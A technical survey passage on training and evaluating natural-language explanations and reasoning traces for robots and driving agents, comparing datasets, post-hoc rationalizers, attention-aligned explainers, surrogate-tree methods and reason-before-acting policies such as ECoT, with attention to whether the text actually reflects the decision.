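DeepSeek-R1 has to reach an answer by itself, so its text is less likely to be a justification written for an action it already knew. The builders found that this works only if the caption doesn't contain the answer. When it did, the model took the answer from the caption, and the reasoning was useless for training.

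The caption can also introduce errors. If it describes a closed drawer as open, the reasoning will treat the drawer as open, and the cleaning step removes the wording that would have shown where the mistake came from. The reasoning also cannot mention anything the caption leaves out, even if it is obvious in the video.

For some tasks, the builders did give the labeller the answer. One set of 10,000 simulated clips tests whether a model notices that an object has vanished while hidden from view. The labelling prompt hinted at which objects had disappeared, and the builders deleted the hints from the final training data. For another set of 30,000 clips, the labeller had to explain how to tell whether a video is running forwards or backwards, and the prompt revealed the direction. The resulting text reads as if the writer had worked out the answer from the video. For a set of image puzzles,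 however, the builders withheld the answer and kept only the examples that DeepSeek-R1 solved correctly.

### Tying each decision to a cause

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving system from NVIDIA, is built on a Cosmos-Reason model and trained on a new dataset called Chain of Causation. The paper lists three faults in earlier driving explanations. Some give general advice, such as to be cautious, without specifying a decision. Some cite background facts that are irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather. Others mention events that happened after the decision, because the labeller had watched the whole video.

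The new dataset addresses the first fault with a fixed list of decisions. Seven concern speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight concern steering, such as changing lanes or moving over within the lane. Each example gets at most one decision of each type. Labellers then record only the causes that directly influence the decision, drawing on an open list that includes road users, traffic lights, lane markings and the planned route.

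The labelling procedure keeps explanations from referring to the future. When the car reacts to something, the labelled moment is usually half a second before the car starts to change its behaviour. A human labeller first sees only the two seconds before that moment and marks the possible causes. The labelling tool then shows the next six seconds, which reveal what the car did. If the driving was illegal or unsafe, the labeller discards the clip. Otherwise, the labeller selects the car's decision and writes an explanation using only the causes already marked, plus route instructions or traffic rules where they apply.

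A second annotator checks every human label, and experienced auditors also review 10% to 20% of them. One labelling rule is to prefer the immediate cause. If a car stops third in a queue at a red light, the label should cite the stopped car ahead, not the light. The test from the previous section gives the same result, because stopping would still be right if the light turned green and the car ahead didn't move. Another rule is to mark a decision with no visible cause as unobserved rather than make up a reason. Neither BDD-X's two boxes nor the ALFWorld template provides this option.

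Humans verified about 10% of the data. For the rest, simple rules detect when the car changes its motion, and GPT-5 writes the labels. GPT-5 receives the video and the car's path and movements, and is told to look for causes in the first two seconds. That instruction is less likely to keep later events out of the labels than a tool that hides them.

To check quality, the builders had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about whether, in 2,000 examples, the decision was right, the causes were present, and the causes led to the decision. Its answers matched human reviewers' answers 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured explanations scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones, but this relative figure doesn't show what share of the explanations is correct. GPT-5 also wrote many of the labels it graded, so it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make, although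 its agreement with human reviewers makes this less of a worry.

Alpamayo-R1 receives the same two seconds of history that its training labels draw on, so it can in principle observe every cause they cite. But that window may leave out the driver's actual reason. A driver may have slowed down because of a sign she passed ten seconds earlier, in which case the labeller will mark the cause "unobserved" or, if less careful, cite something else that was in view.

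### Reasons invented to fit the action

In all these methods except the drivers' commentary, someone other than the demonstrator supplies the reason, and in most of them the writer already knows the action. Suppose a woman steers a household robot to fetch a mug. She sends it to the left counter because that is the nearest surface, and the mug happens to be there, though the robot can't see it until it arrives. A language model with the whole recording might explain the move as "The mug is on the left counter". A ban on future information rules out this explanation, because the mug was not visible to the robot when it set off.

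The labeller might instead write "People often leave mugs on counters, so I will look there first". This sentence contains no forbidden fact, but it still depends on the outcome. If the woman had gone to a cabinet and found the mug there, the labeller would have written that people keep mugs in cabinets. In their template for corrections, Choudhury and Sodhi instruct the teacher not to name the object's location and suggest this kind of general remark, that such items are often found in such places.

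Suppose that in 100 recordings the demonstrator goes straight to the mug, which is in a cabinet 60 times and on a counter 40 times. The training data will contain 60 reasons for looking in cabinets and 40 for looking on counters, each matching the action taken. In a new kitchen, the agent can give either kind of reason, but neither indicates where this mug is. The agent has also never seen a reason that conflicts with the action taken, so it can learn to choose the action by some other means and add a matching reason.

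Builders can catch some of these reasons by changing what the labeller is given. If it receives only the recording up to the moment of the action, it can't report that the mug is on the counter. If the action is hidden too, the labeller has to choose one and explain it. The builder can then keep only the examples in which that choice matches the recording. With the mug, the labeller would often choose wrongly, which would show that the scene alone did not determine where to go. Some of its correct choices would still be luck. A builder can also swap in a false action, such as going to the sofa, and ask for a reason. If the labeller justifies the false action just as confidently, its reasons reveal little about why an action is right.

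Choi and colleagues' filter, which checks whether the action follows from the reasons, would not catch either sentence about the mug. Going to the left counter follows even more clearly from the leaked fact than from the general remark, so the filter needs another check that compares each stated fact with what the agent had seen by then.

None of these checks can reveal the woman's real reason, which was that the counter was nearest. Someone has to ask her, preferably while she is steering, because people also make up reasons afterward.

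### The datasets compared

Most of these labelling schemes require an explanation of why an action makes sense, but not a comparison with other actions. Choudhury and Sodhi's corrections are a partial exception, because each new reason should explain why the corrected action is preferable to the agent's original one. THOR-EAE, the dataset of simulated rooms from the previous section, is designed specifically for such comparisons.

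| Dataset | Setting | Size | Who wrote the explanations | Comparison with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-X | Human driving, mostly urban | 6,984 videos, over 26,000 actions | Crowd workers watching the video | Not required |
| SAX | Driving in London | 9.5 hours, 491 sequences | Drivers, speaking as they drove | Not required |
| SNEI | Robots among pedestrians | 2,000 scenes, over 40,000 question-answer pairs | Human annotators looking at one image | Not required |
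| THOR-EAE | Simulated rooms | Over 840,000 images | Annotators using a decision criterion | Yes, the sentence should show why the action is best |
| ALFWorld labels (Choudhury and Sodhi) | Household text game | 3,257 games, plus corrections | GPT-4o | In the corrections, with the agent's original action |
| *Think Twice, Act Once* | Simulated homes | About 16,500 runs | o3, given the whole run | Not required |
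| *Cosmos-Reason1*, embodied part | Robots, people and vehicles | About 1.2 million reasoning examples | Mostly DeepSeek-R1, working from captions | Not required |
| Chain of Causation | Driving | Evaluation set of 2,000; about 10% of all data human-verified | Human annotators and GPT-5 | Not required |

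## Explaining after the action or alongside it

Explanations like those in the previous section can train a model to describe an agent's actions without changing how the agent acts. In one design, a separate explainer reads the situation and the chosen action, then writes a sentence about them. In another, a single network outputs both the action and the sentence. If the sentence doesn't affect the action, deleting it wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, so it can't be part of what produced the action. It may still be an accurate report. A speedometer doesn't turn the wheels, but drivers can rely on it because a mechanism connects the two. Likewise, an explanation's value as evidence depends on what connects the explainer to the policy.

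### Rationales for Frogger

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built an early explainer for an agent that acts in steps. They used the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. They called their method rationalization because the explainer gives the kind of rationale a human player might give.

Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud and matched their own remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers turned these remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that produces suitable sentences for each situation, so they could mark a generated sentence right or wrong. They then used the grammar to produce the training text.

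The explainer is an encoder-decoder network, a design borrowed from machine translation. The encoder reads a string of symbols that describes the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterwards. The decoder uses the encoder's output to write a sentence one word at a time. Because the input includes the board after the move, the explainer has information that no player has when choosing a move.

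On three maps, between 69% and 80% of the sentences matched the grammar rule for their situation. Always using the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%, so the network had learned which remark suits which situation. But it receives only the agent's position and move, so two agents that make the same move for different reasons get the same explanation.

The researchers then asked 53 people to imagine living in a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. One robot gave rationales, another announced its moves ("I will move right"), and a third displayed numerical utilities. The rationalizing robot got the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and the numerical robot got the most last-place rankings. Because all three moved identically, the rankings could only reflect how the robots expressed themselves. One participant said that the rationalizing robot felt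 like a friend, while another complained that it talked too much.

For a second version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) replaced the grammar with explanations spoken by players. Their version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the transcript immediately or while reviewing the whole game. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 explanations. The network learned some transcription errors that were left uncorrected, so one of its rationales expresses concern about where "the law" is going, apparently meaning the log.

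The researchers trained two explainers. The focused-view explainer received only the 7 by 7 block of squares around the frog, which is enough for a reinforcement learning agent to learn to play well. The complete-view explainer received the entire board. For the same step to the right, the focused-view explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front, while the complete-view explanation was that a central position would leave more time to react.

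In the first user study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales. One came from an explainer, one was a human explanation that three researchers had agreed was the best available, and one was a random human explanation from the corpus. Half the participants saw the focused-view explainer and half the complete-view one. They rated each rationale from 1 to 5 on four statements:

- Confidence: it makes me confident that the character can do its task.
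- Human-likeness: it looks like the work of a human.
- Adequate justification: it adequately justifies the action.
- Understandability: it helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both explainers beat the random explanations on all four ratings, and the best human explanations beat both explainers. The random explanations were easy to beat because most of them concerned some other situation. The participants' comments clarify what the ratings measure. Their confidence rose when a rationale showed foresight. They disagreed about human-likeness because some took mistakes in the text as a sign of a human author and others took them as a sign of a computer. Some judged understandability by asking themselves whether they would have given the same reason, which is a test of plausibility.

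Another 65 people compared the two explainers directly.

| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Many participants said they chose the complete-view agent because it thought ahead. One expected to catch its mistakes earlier by knowing its plans. But both agents made the same moves, which came from human players. The apparent difference in foresight came from how much of the board the text generator received. If a builder attached the complete-view explainer to an agent that sees only the 7 by 7 window, the explainer could justify a move by mentioning a log that the agent can't see, and people would probably trust the agent more for it.

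A Frogger rationale is therefore evidence of what human players tend to say about a move like the agent's, but not of why the agent made the move or how far ahead it plans.

### Tying the text to what a driving controller attends to

The BDD-X dataset came with an explainer that is more closely connected to the policy. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* distinguishes introspective explanations, which are based on a system's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify its behaviour after the fact. The Frogger explainers produce rationalizations. To produce introspective explanations, the researchers used attention, the part of a network that sets how much weight each region of an image gets.

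Their driving controller receives the last four video frames, which a convolutional network converts into a grid of 12 by 20 regions. A list of numbers $x_i$ describes each region. The controller assigns the regions weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, and computes

$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

The model predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from $y$ and its memory of earlier frames. If nearly all the weight is on a traffic light, the rest of the image can hardly affect the prediction.

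A second network writes a description and a reason, like the pairs in BDD-X. It receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course, along with image features. The researchers compared three ways of choosing those features. With strong alignment, the text network uses the controller's own weights. With weak alignment, it computes its own weights $\alpha^j$ and pays a penalty for departing from the controller's weights $\alpha^c$:

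$$\lambda \sum_i \alpha^c_i\,(\log \alpha^c_i - \log \alpha^j_i)$$

If the controller puts 0.8 of its weight on the traffic light and 0.2 on a parked car, and the text network does the reverse, the sum is 0.83. It falls to zero when the two agree. The third method drops the penalty, so its explanations are rationalizations. In one video, the controller attended to a vehicle ahead. The aligned networks generated the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned network missed that vehicle and generated the explanation that the car was turning right.

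The researchers trained the controller first and then froze it, so training the text network could not alter the driving. Three judges rated each explanation for 250 stretches of video, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two accepted it. The judges accepted 66.0% of explanations with weak alignment, 64.0% with no alignment and 62.4% with strong alignment. The best and worst methods differed by only nine explanations, which is too few to rank the methods. Both aligned versions scored higher than the unaligned one on automatic measures of overlap with human-written reasons.

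Neither result shows whether the explanations are faithful, because the judges looked at the video and the automatic measures used reasons written by people who had watched it. The training data is also a problem, because each example pairs the controller's prediction with a sentence about what the human driver did. When the driver braked but the controller predicted acceleration, the text network learns to explain braking.

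Attention also doesn't show what caused an action. Weight on the traffic light shows that the controller attended to it, but not that the colour of the light made a difference. The researchers note that a region can attract attention without affecting the output. Earlier work had tested for such regions and removed them, which cut the highlighted area by about 60%, but the researchers left this step for future work. They did make the controller concentrate on fewer regions, but this raised the mean error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s² at the setting they used for the human ratings, and to 5.02 at the strongest setting.

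An aligned explanation is some evidence that the controller gave weight to the part of the scene the explanation mentions. But the reason given after "because" is still a guess learned from human observers.

### Explaining a policy from its behaviour alone

Some policies don't offer an attention map, or their owner won't share one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explain such policies by imitating them with a surrogate, a simpler model that a person can read. Their method has three steps:

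1. Train a decision tree to copy the policy. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether a certain room contains rubble, and ends in an action. During training, the tree also controls the agent for a while, and the policy's choices in the situations it reaches become new examples. The builder must therefore be able to query the policy, though not look inside it.
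2. For the action to be explained, follow the tree from its first question to that action. The questions and answers along the way form the decision path, which a template turns into plain sentences.
3. Give the path and the action to a language model, together with a description of the environment and three explanations written by a human expert. The prompt warns that the agent may be choosing badly.

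The main tests took place in a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The researchers programmed three behaviours. "Search" agents explore every room before doing anything else, "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and "Fixed" agents repeat a movement pattern and ignore everything. Because the researchers had written the policies, they could check the explanations against what each agent was actually pursuing, which was impossible for the driving controller.

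Some moves fit both searching and rescuing. For example, the engineer may go east when both an unexplored room and a pile of rubble lie in that direction. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy in these ambiguous cases, and for the Fixed agents in general. The figures for Rescue and Search are based on only 20 explanations each.

| True behaviour | Given the decision path | Given sample states and actions instead | Given neither |
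|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous moves | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous moves | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that an agent at a disaster site was trying to rescue people. It was therefore often right about the Rescue agents, but it almost never recognised the others. A language model given only the scene and the action explains what a sensible agent would have been doing, much as the Frogger explainer gives the explanation a human player would have given.

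The path also greatly reduced hallucinations (false statements in the explanations). Giving GPT-4 sample states and actions sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information about the policy, apparently because its explanations were more cautious when it had no information. However, the hallucination rate did not predict how well GPT-4 could use its explanation to work out the agent's next action.

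Twenty-nine people, mostly college students, then tried to predict the agent's next action. They did significantly better with path-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on sample states and actions, or the bare path in template sentences. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher, though the paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison. People did not do significantly better or worse with a human expert's explanations than with the path-based ones, but a study this small could easily miss a difference.

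The participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They liked the explanations based on sample states and actions about as much as the path-based ones, even though the path-based ones led to far better predictions. In interviews, some admitted that they had noticed an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway, because it might have been true of some other agent.

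Participants also marked statements they thought were false, but their marks weren't significantly related to the actual hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations and that builders should prevent them. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out some ability to detect them, but the recommendation is still sensible because builders can't count on that ability.

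How much to trust a surrogate depends partly on how well it copies the policy. The trees chose the same action as the policy in 83% to 100% of cases at the disaster site, 78% in the game Pacman and 75% in a grid world where the agent looks for a red ball. When the tree and the policy choose different actions, the system gives no explanation, which avoids some errors but leaves the person without help in those cases. The programmed policies were probably easier for a tree to copy than a neural network trained on human demonstrations would be.

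A tree can choose the same actions as the agent for different reasons. For example, the robot arm always picks up the leftmost object. If that object was also nearest the edge in every training scene, a tree could copy the arm perfectly by choosing the object nearest the edge. The language model would then wrongly describe the arm as preventing a fall. Adding scenes where the leftmost object isn't nearest the edge would expose the mistake, provided that the tree can use both properties. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but, like Jacovi and Goldberg, ask only that an explanation be faithful enough for its purpose. Their prediction study supports this for the behaviours tested. A surrogate explanation is evidence of a pattern in the agent's behaviour, and it is most reliable in situations like those used to fit the tree.

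Their trees also need separate facts as input, such as which rooms contain rubble, so they can't directly explain a policy that works from camera images.

A related approach describes a whole policy instead of a single action. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, converts an agent's recorded experience into text and has a language model summarise it in stages, combining several candidate summaries into one. Users strongly preferred these summaries to selected clips of the agent. Admoni warns that as summaries become more abstract and fluent, it is harder to tell whether they match the agent's behaviour. For example, a recording can more easily confirm that the agent "turned left at the second ghost" than that it "avoids danger".

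### One model for words and movement

A builder can also train the policy itself to state its intent. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained one vision-language model to output an intent caption and a movement together. They used the Language-Table dataset, in which a robot arm pushes objects around a board. Each of the 23,019 recordings has a long-term goal and is divided into shorter segments, each with a caption describing what the arm is doing. There are almost 400,000 captions in total.

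The model receives an image and the goal, and learns to reproduce the caption and the movement. As in OpenVLA, special tokens stand for ranges of movement. With the caption first, the loss on one example is

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i}, o, g) \;-\; \sum_j \log p_\theta(a_j \mid a_{<j}, w, o, g)$$

where $w$ is the caption, $a$ the action tokens, $o$ the image and $g$ the goal. Each sum rewards matching the recording. No term checks whether the caption fits the movement, and Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees it. The loss also treats all wrong tokens alike, so predicting a movement one step away from the correct one can cost as much as predicting one in a completely different direction.

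The caption can affect the movement only if the model outputs the caption first. In the formula, the action tokens come after the caption and depend on it, as in the next section's models that reason before they act. Wulff and colleagues also trained a version that outputs the action first, so the caption can take the chosen movement into account but can't influence it.

The researchers compared the trained model's output with the recordings and never had it control the arm, so they did not measure task success. One measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when the predicted and recorded movements point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some models had extra training on RoboVQA, a set of questions and answers about robot tasks.

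| Output | Extra training on RoboVQA | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | No | 0.015 | 0.0023 |
| Caption and movement | No | 0.011 | 0.0024 |
| Movement only | Yes | 0.011 | 0.0023 |
| Caption and movement | Yes | 0.160 | 0.0020 |

Wulff and colleagues conclude that captions can improve the movements. In this comparison, the improvement appeared only after the extra training, although a separate test found a similar improvement when the model divided movements into fewer ranges. Even the best similarity, 0.16, is poor, since it corresponds to a movement about 81 degrees away from the recorded one. The typical error was about 0.045, nearly as large as the biggest movement the tokens cover, which is 0.05 each way along an axis. Putting the action first raised the similarity from 0.011 to 0.038, which is too little to matter. There may be several good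 ways to push an object, so a mismatch with the recording isn't always a mistake, but these results give no reason to expect that the arm would make the movements described in its captions.

Using one network does not guarantee faithful captions either, because the network can rely on one part of the image for the caption and another for the movement. Still, an intent caption is easier to check than a rationale, because anyone watching can compare it with what the robot does. If the robot announces that it will push the star to the centre and the arm heads for the corner, the supervisor can stop it without knowing anything about the network. Once a builder has measured how often the captions and movements agree, a caption is evidence of what the robot is about to do, though not of whether the action is a good one.

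Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explainable Affordance Learning with Embodied Caption*, use intent captions to decide where on an object a robot should act. The right place depends on the action, because a robot would beat a drum in one place and carry it by another. Their model picks an action word and an object word and inserts them into a sentence such as "I will beat the drum". Here the same two words also determine which part of the image the model highlights, so the caption is good evidence of which action the highlighted area is meant for, even when the model has chosen the wrong action. For object types seen in training, the model named the correct action for 65.9% of test images. For new types this fell to 46.7%, so more than half of the highlighted areas were based on the wrong action.

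## Training agents to reason in words before they act

If the agent writes its text first, the text can influence the action. An agent of this kind looks at the scene, writes a reasoning trace $z$, and then generates an action $a$ from both the trace and the observation $o$, which here includes the instruction:

$$\pi(a,z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z,o)$$

The first factor is the probability of writing that trace in this situation, and the second is the probability of the action given that trace. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) train one network to model both probabilities by minimizing a weighted sum of a text loss and an action loss, much like the caption-first loss in the previous section. During training, the action always follows a trace written to fit it, but at run time the agent has only its own trace, which may be wrong.

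The factorisation does not guarantee that the action depends on the trace. Any joint probability can be written this way, and the second factor still includes the observation, so the policy can choose an action from the observation alone. The arm from the first section could write that the glass is near the edge and then take the glass because it is leftmost. If $\pi(a \mid z,o)$ is the same for every trace $z$, the trace has no effect on the action.

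### Inside an Embodied Chain-of-Thought

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write a trace with a fixed structure before each action. They called the method Embodied Chain-of-Thought (ECoT). One of its traces, for a robot arm holding a toy mushroom, had these parts:

- The task restates the instruction, which was to put the mushroom in the white cup.
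- The plan lists the steps: go to the mushroom, pick it up, go to the cup, and put the mushroom in.
- The subtask is the step to do now, with a reason. The arm already has the mushroom, so it should go to the cup.
- The move is a short command, also with a reason. The cup is below the arm, so the arm should move down.
- The gripper position gives the gripper's pixel coordinates in the image.
- The visible objects are a list of names, each with the coordinates of a box around the object.

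The reason given for the move was false, because the cup was in front of the gripper. A person watching could see the mistake and knew which line to correct. But like most of the labels described earlier, ECoT's labels don't have to include an alternative, so even a correct trace may not include a reason for choosing that move over another.

Zawalski and colleagues produced the labels automatically from Bridge V2, a dataset of human-controlled robot recordings:

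1. A vision-language model described the scene, and an object detector drew boxes around the objects.
2. A program compared the arm's position with its position four steps later and turned the difference into a command such as "move left". There are 729 possible commands, but only 54 of them each account for more than 0.1% of the data.
3. Two more vision models located the gripper in the image.
4. The language model Gemini 1.0 received the instruction, the scene description and the list of movements. It wrote the plan, chose the current subtask for each step, and gave reasons for the subtasks and movements.

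The pipeline labelled more than 2.5 million steps in seven days. The move commands record what the arm was measured doing next, but Gemini invented the reasons to fit movements it had been given, as many of the labellers described earlier did. Gemini worked from text alone, and its prompt described the movements as the output of an optimal policy.

This difference affects what the network can learn. The move command almost specifies the recorded action, so the network could predict the action well from the command alone, without using the reason that precedes it.

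### What the trace adds to performance

Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per policy on a real robot arm. The tasks involved unfamiliar objects, spatial relations such as "left" and "right", and instructions not in the training data. They trained both ECoT policies and this version of OpenVLA on the same robot recordings. RT-2-X is a much larger model from Google, trained on more robot data.

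| Policy | Success, familiar camera view | Success, new camera view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| RT-2-X, no reasoning | 47% | 48% |
| Reasoning about subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| Full ECoT | 66% | 64% |

Averaged over the two views, the full reasoning trace raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points. Reasoning only about subtasks helped much less, so the parts about positions and movements matter. But with the familiar view, OpenVLA put a mushroom in a tall cup in 80% of attempts, while ECoT did so in 30%.

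The traces also helped the researchers diagnose failures. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver in its trace and reached for the hammer. The main reason to treat the trace as an explanation is that it shows a mistake that would account for the movement. Zawalski and colleagues caution that the model could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that traces and actions often agreed closely.

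Wu, Li and colleagues studied cases in which a robot's written plan and its actions disagree. In one example, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. In one test, the written plans for familiar tasks were 100% accurate, and most failures came from actions that didn't carry out the plans. The researchers call this a lack of faithfulness, but this report calls it a lack of reasoning-action consistency. Researchers can measure this consistency by watching the robot, and a later section covers ways to reward it during training.

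### Correcting the trace

If the action depends on the trace, a person should be able to change the action by editing the trace. Zawalski and colleagues tested this on three of their hardest kinds of task, where ECoT succeeded only 32% of the time without help. An operator could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the policy continued from the new trace, which stayed fixed for five steps.

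The corrections increased success "by 48%". This is sometimes quoted as a rise from 32% to 80%, but 80% doesn't appear in the text of the original paper. It is correct if the 48% means percentage points, which is how the paper reports its other gains in success. A relative increase of 48% would raise the success rate to only about 47%.

OpenVLA and RT-2-X also received one correction per attempt, which ChatGPT worked into their instructions, but neither benefited as much as ECoT. In a later test, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a policy a corrupted instruction along with the reasoning trace it generates for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate.

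The ECoT experiment is good evidence that the trace can steer the robot, but it doesn't show which part of the trace matters. The rewritten traces usually changed the reason and the command together. In one of the examples given to ChatGPT, the operator says "go right", and the new trace contains both a reason, that the towel is to the right, and a command to move right. The operator never mentioned where the towel was. ChatGPT supplied that reason to fit the command, and the arm might have moved the same way without it. To find out whether the reason matters, a builder would have to change it while keeping the command the same.

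### The cost of writing first

OpenVLA generates seven tokens for each action, while ECoT generates about 350 in total. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that each ECoT step took 5.0 seconds in simulation and 5.6 seconds with a real arm on a high-end consumer graphics card. In five seconds, an object sliding at 10 centimetres per second moves half a metre, so the arm would reach for a place the object had left.

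Zawalski and colleagues tried keeping the high-level parts of ECoT's reasoning trace fixed for five steps at a time. This made ECoT 24% faster, and its success rate rose from 63% to 72%, though they ran only 25 trials. When Duan and colleagues tried a similar method on their own real-robot tasks, the success rate fell from 64.0% to 47.8%.

Fast ECoT reuses earlier thoughts more thoroughly, and it needs no retraining. Duan and colleagues found that an average of only 8.4% of the plan's text changed from one step to the next. The original method writes the parts of the trace one after another. Fast ECoT writes them and the action in parallel, taking what each one needs from the previous step's trace. For example, the new subtask depends on the old plan, and the new action depends on the whole old trace as well as the new image.

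The parts of the reasoning trace vary greatly in length, and ordinary parallel processing would pad the short ones to match the longest. Fast ECoT avoids this by starting a new part as soon as another finishes. In its asynchronous version, the robot also acts as soon as the action is ready, while the rest of the trace updates in the background.

| Method | Time per step, simulation | Success, simulation | Time per step, real arm | Success, real arm |
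|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 4,997 ms | 70.3% | 5,556 ms | 64.0% |
| Fast ECoT | 2,156 ms | 80.0% | 2,479 ms | 63.3% |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 686 ms | 77.5% | 716 ms | 70.0% |

The asynchronous version is seven to eight times as fast as the original. Duan and colleagues suggest that reusing text smooths out inconsistencies between steps, which might explain the higher success in simulation. The six-point gain on the real arm could easily be chance, since it comes from 180 trials. Duan and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse works only while the situation stays stable.

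The speed-up makes the trace harder to use as an explanation. If someone moves the cup between two steps, the new trace can give the cup's new position, but the action generated alongside it used the old trace. A supervisor could mistake the new trace for the reason for that action, so the builder should store each action with the trace used to generate it. The mismatch can be larger in the asynchronous version. Its actions also generally depend less on the reasoning, by Duan and colleagues' measure, which a later section describes.

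### Does the agent need to write the trace?

Reasoning text could help a policy in two ways. The policy may use the text when it acts, or training on the text may improve the network so that it acts better even without writing any. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by training policies in different ways on the same robot recordings and reasoning labels.

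In reasoning pre-training, the network first learns to write traces, then to act without them. In reasoning dropout, it learns to write a trace and then act, but some training examples omit the trace, so the finished policy can act without writing one. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with added variations, and on real-robot tasks similar to those in the Bridge data.

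| Training | Writes a trace at run time | LIBERO-90 | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning pre-training | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full ECoT | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

On LIBERO-90, reasoning dropout did as well as full ECoT without generating any reasoning before acting. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks are narrow. The plan for a given task hardly varies, so the network can learn it during training.

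On Bridge, which is more varied, the full trace beat dropout by 17 points but beat pre-training by only 8, a difference within the experiment's uncertainty. Taken at face value, the Bridge results imply that training on the text produced about 70% of ECoT's gain over the policy without reasoning (19 of 27 points) and that writing the trace produced the rest.

Two further tests on LIBERO-90 help explain the benefit. In the first, the researchers replaced the reasoning with 100 to 300 meaningless tokens, which gave the network more computation but no information. Success fell to about 64%, so extra computation alone doesn't account for the gain, at least in the small model they used. In the second, they gave the policy the reasoning during training but didn't train it to write the reasoning itself. Success was 70.3%, compared with 76.4% for dropout, so learning to write the reasoning seems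 to matter.

These results are a reason for caution about using the trace as an explanation. If a policy does equally well without its trace, its success is not evidence that the trace contributed to the decision, though the policy may still use the trace when it has one. The researchers also show successful attempts in which the trace contained false or invented details. Perhaps those details had no effect on the action, or the policy corrected for them using the image.

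The trace probably matters more for some tasks than for others. The Bridge policies picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often when they didn't write traces, and a trace that locates objects and gives reasons for movements could plausibly prevent both errors. Full ECoT succeeded in 67% of attempts to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, compared with 22% for dropout and none for pre-training. But both policies without traces did better than full ECoT at putting a watermelon on a towel. The samples are small, but these differences are a reason to test each kind of task separately before relying on traces for it.

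### Readable and latent reasoning in 2026

Several robot developers still build systems that reason in readable text. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemini Robotics 1.5, which reasons in natural language between actions. A second model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, plans the task and sends the first model an instruction for each step. Google DeepMind claims that the robot's ability to explain its thinking makes its decisions "more transparent". A supervisor can read the text, but it makes a decision more transparent only if it played a part in that decision. Alpamayo-R1, a driving model trained on the Chain of Causation labels described earlier, also produces readable reasoning.

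Many recent systems use a vision-language model to write the reasoning and a flow-matching action expert to produce the movement. *TacitVLA* (2026) uses this division to revisit Chen and colleagues' question. It compares two policies trained on the same sequences, which differ only in whether the action expert can attend to the reasoning text. The policy whose action expert could not attend to the text did as well as the other in all four test settings. Its delay was up to 3.4 times shorter because it did not have to wait for the text.

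Some tasks need the text as memory, for instance to record which steps are complete. For these tasks, *TacitVLA* writes the text while the robot is moving, so that it is ready for a later decision. A builder could show this text to a supervisor, but it can't have affected the movement already under way. The text is closer to the commentary in the previous section than to ECoT's trace.

*Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) uses reasoning text only during training. An extra component pushes the network's internal representation of each action towards a numerical summary of a sentence about the physical reasoning behind that action. The builder then discards the component, leaving an ordinary VLA that runs at its usual speed and gives no reasons.

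*$R^3$* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It uses reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model whose reasoning steers a separate, frozen policy that follows language commands. Varying how much the model could reason at run time showed that explicit reasoning improved generalization beyond the gain from training on it. This fits the Bridge results better than the LIBERO-90 results. The design may also matter, because a frozen policy that follows language commands has less opportunity to learn the reasoning and act without it.

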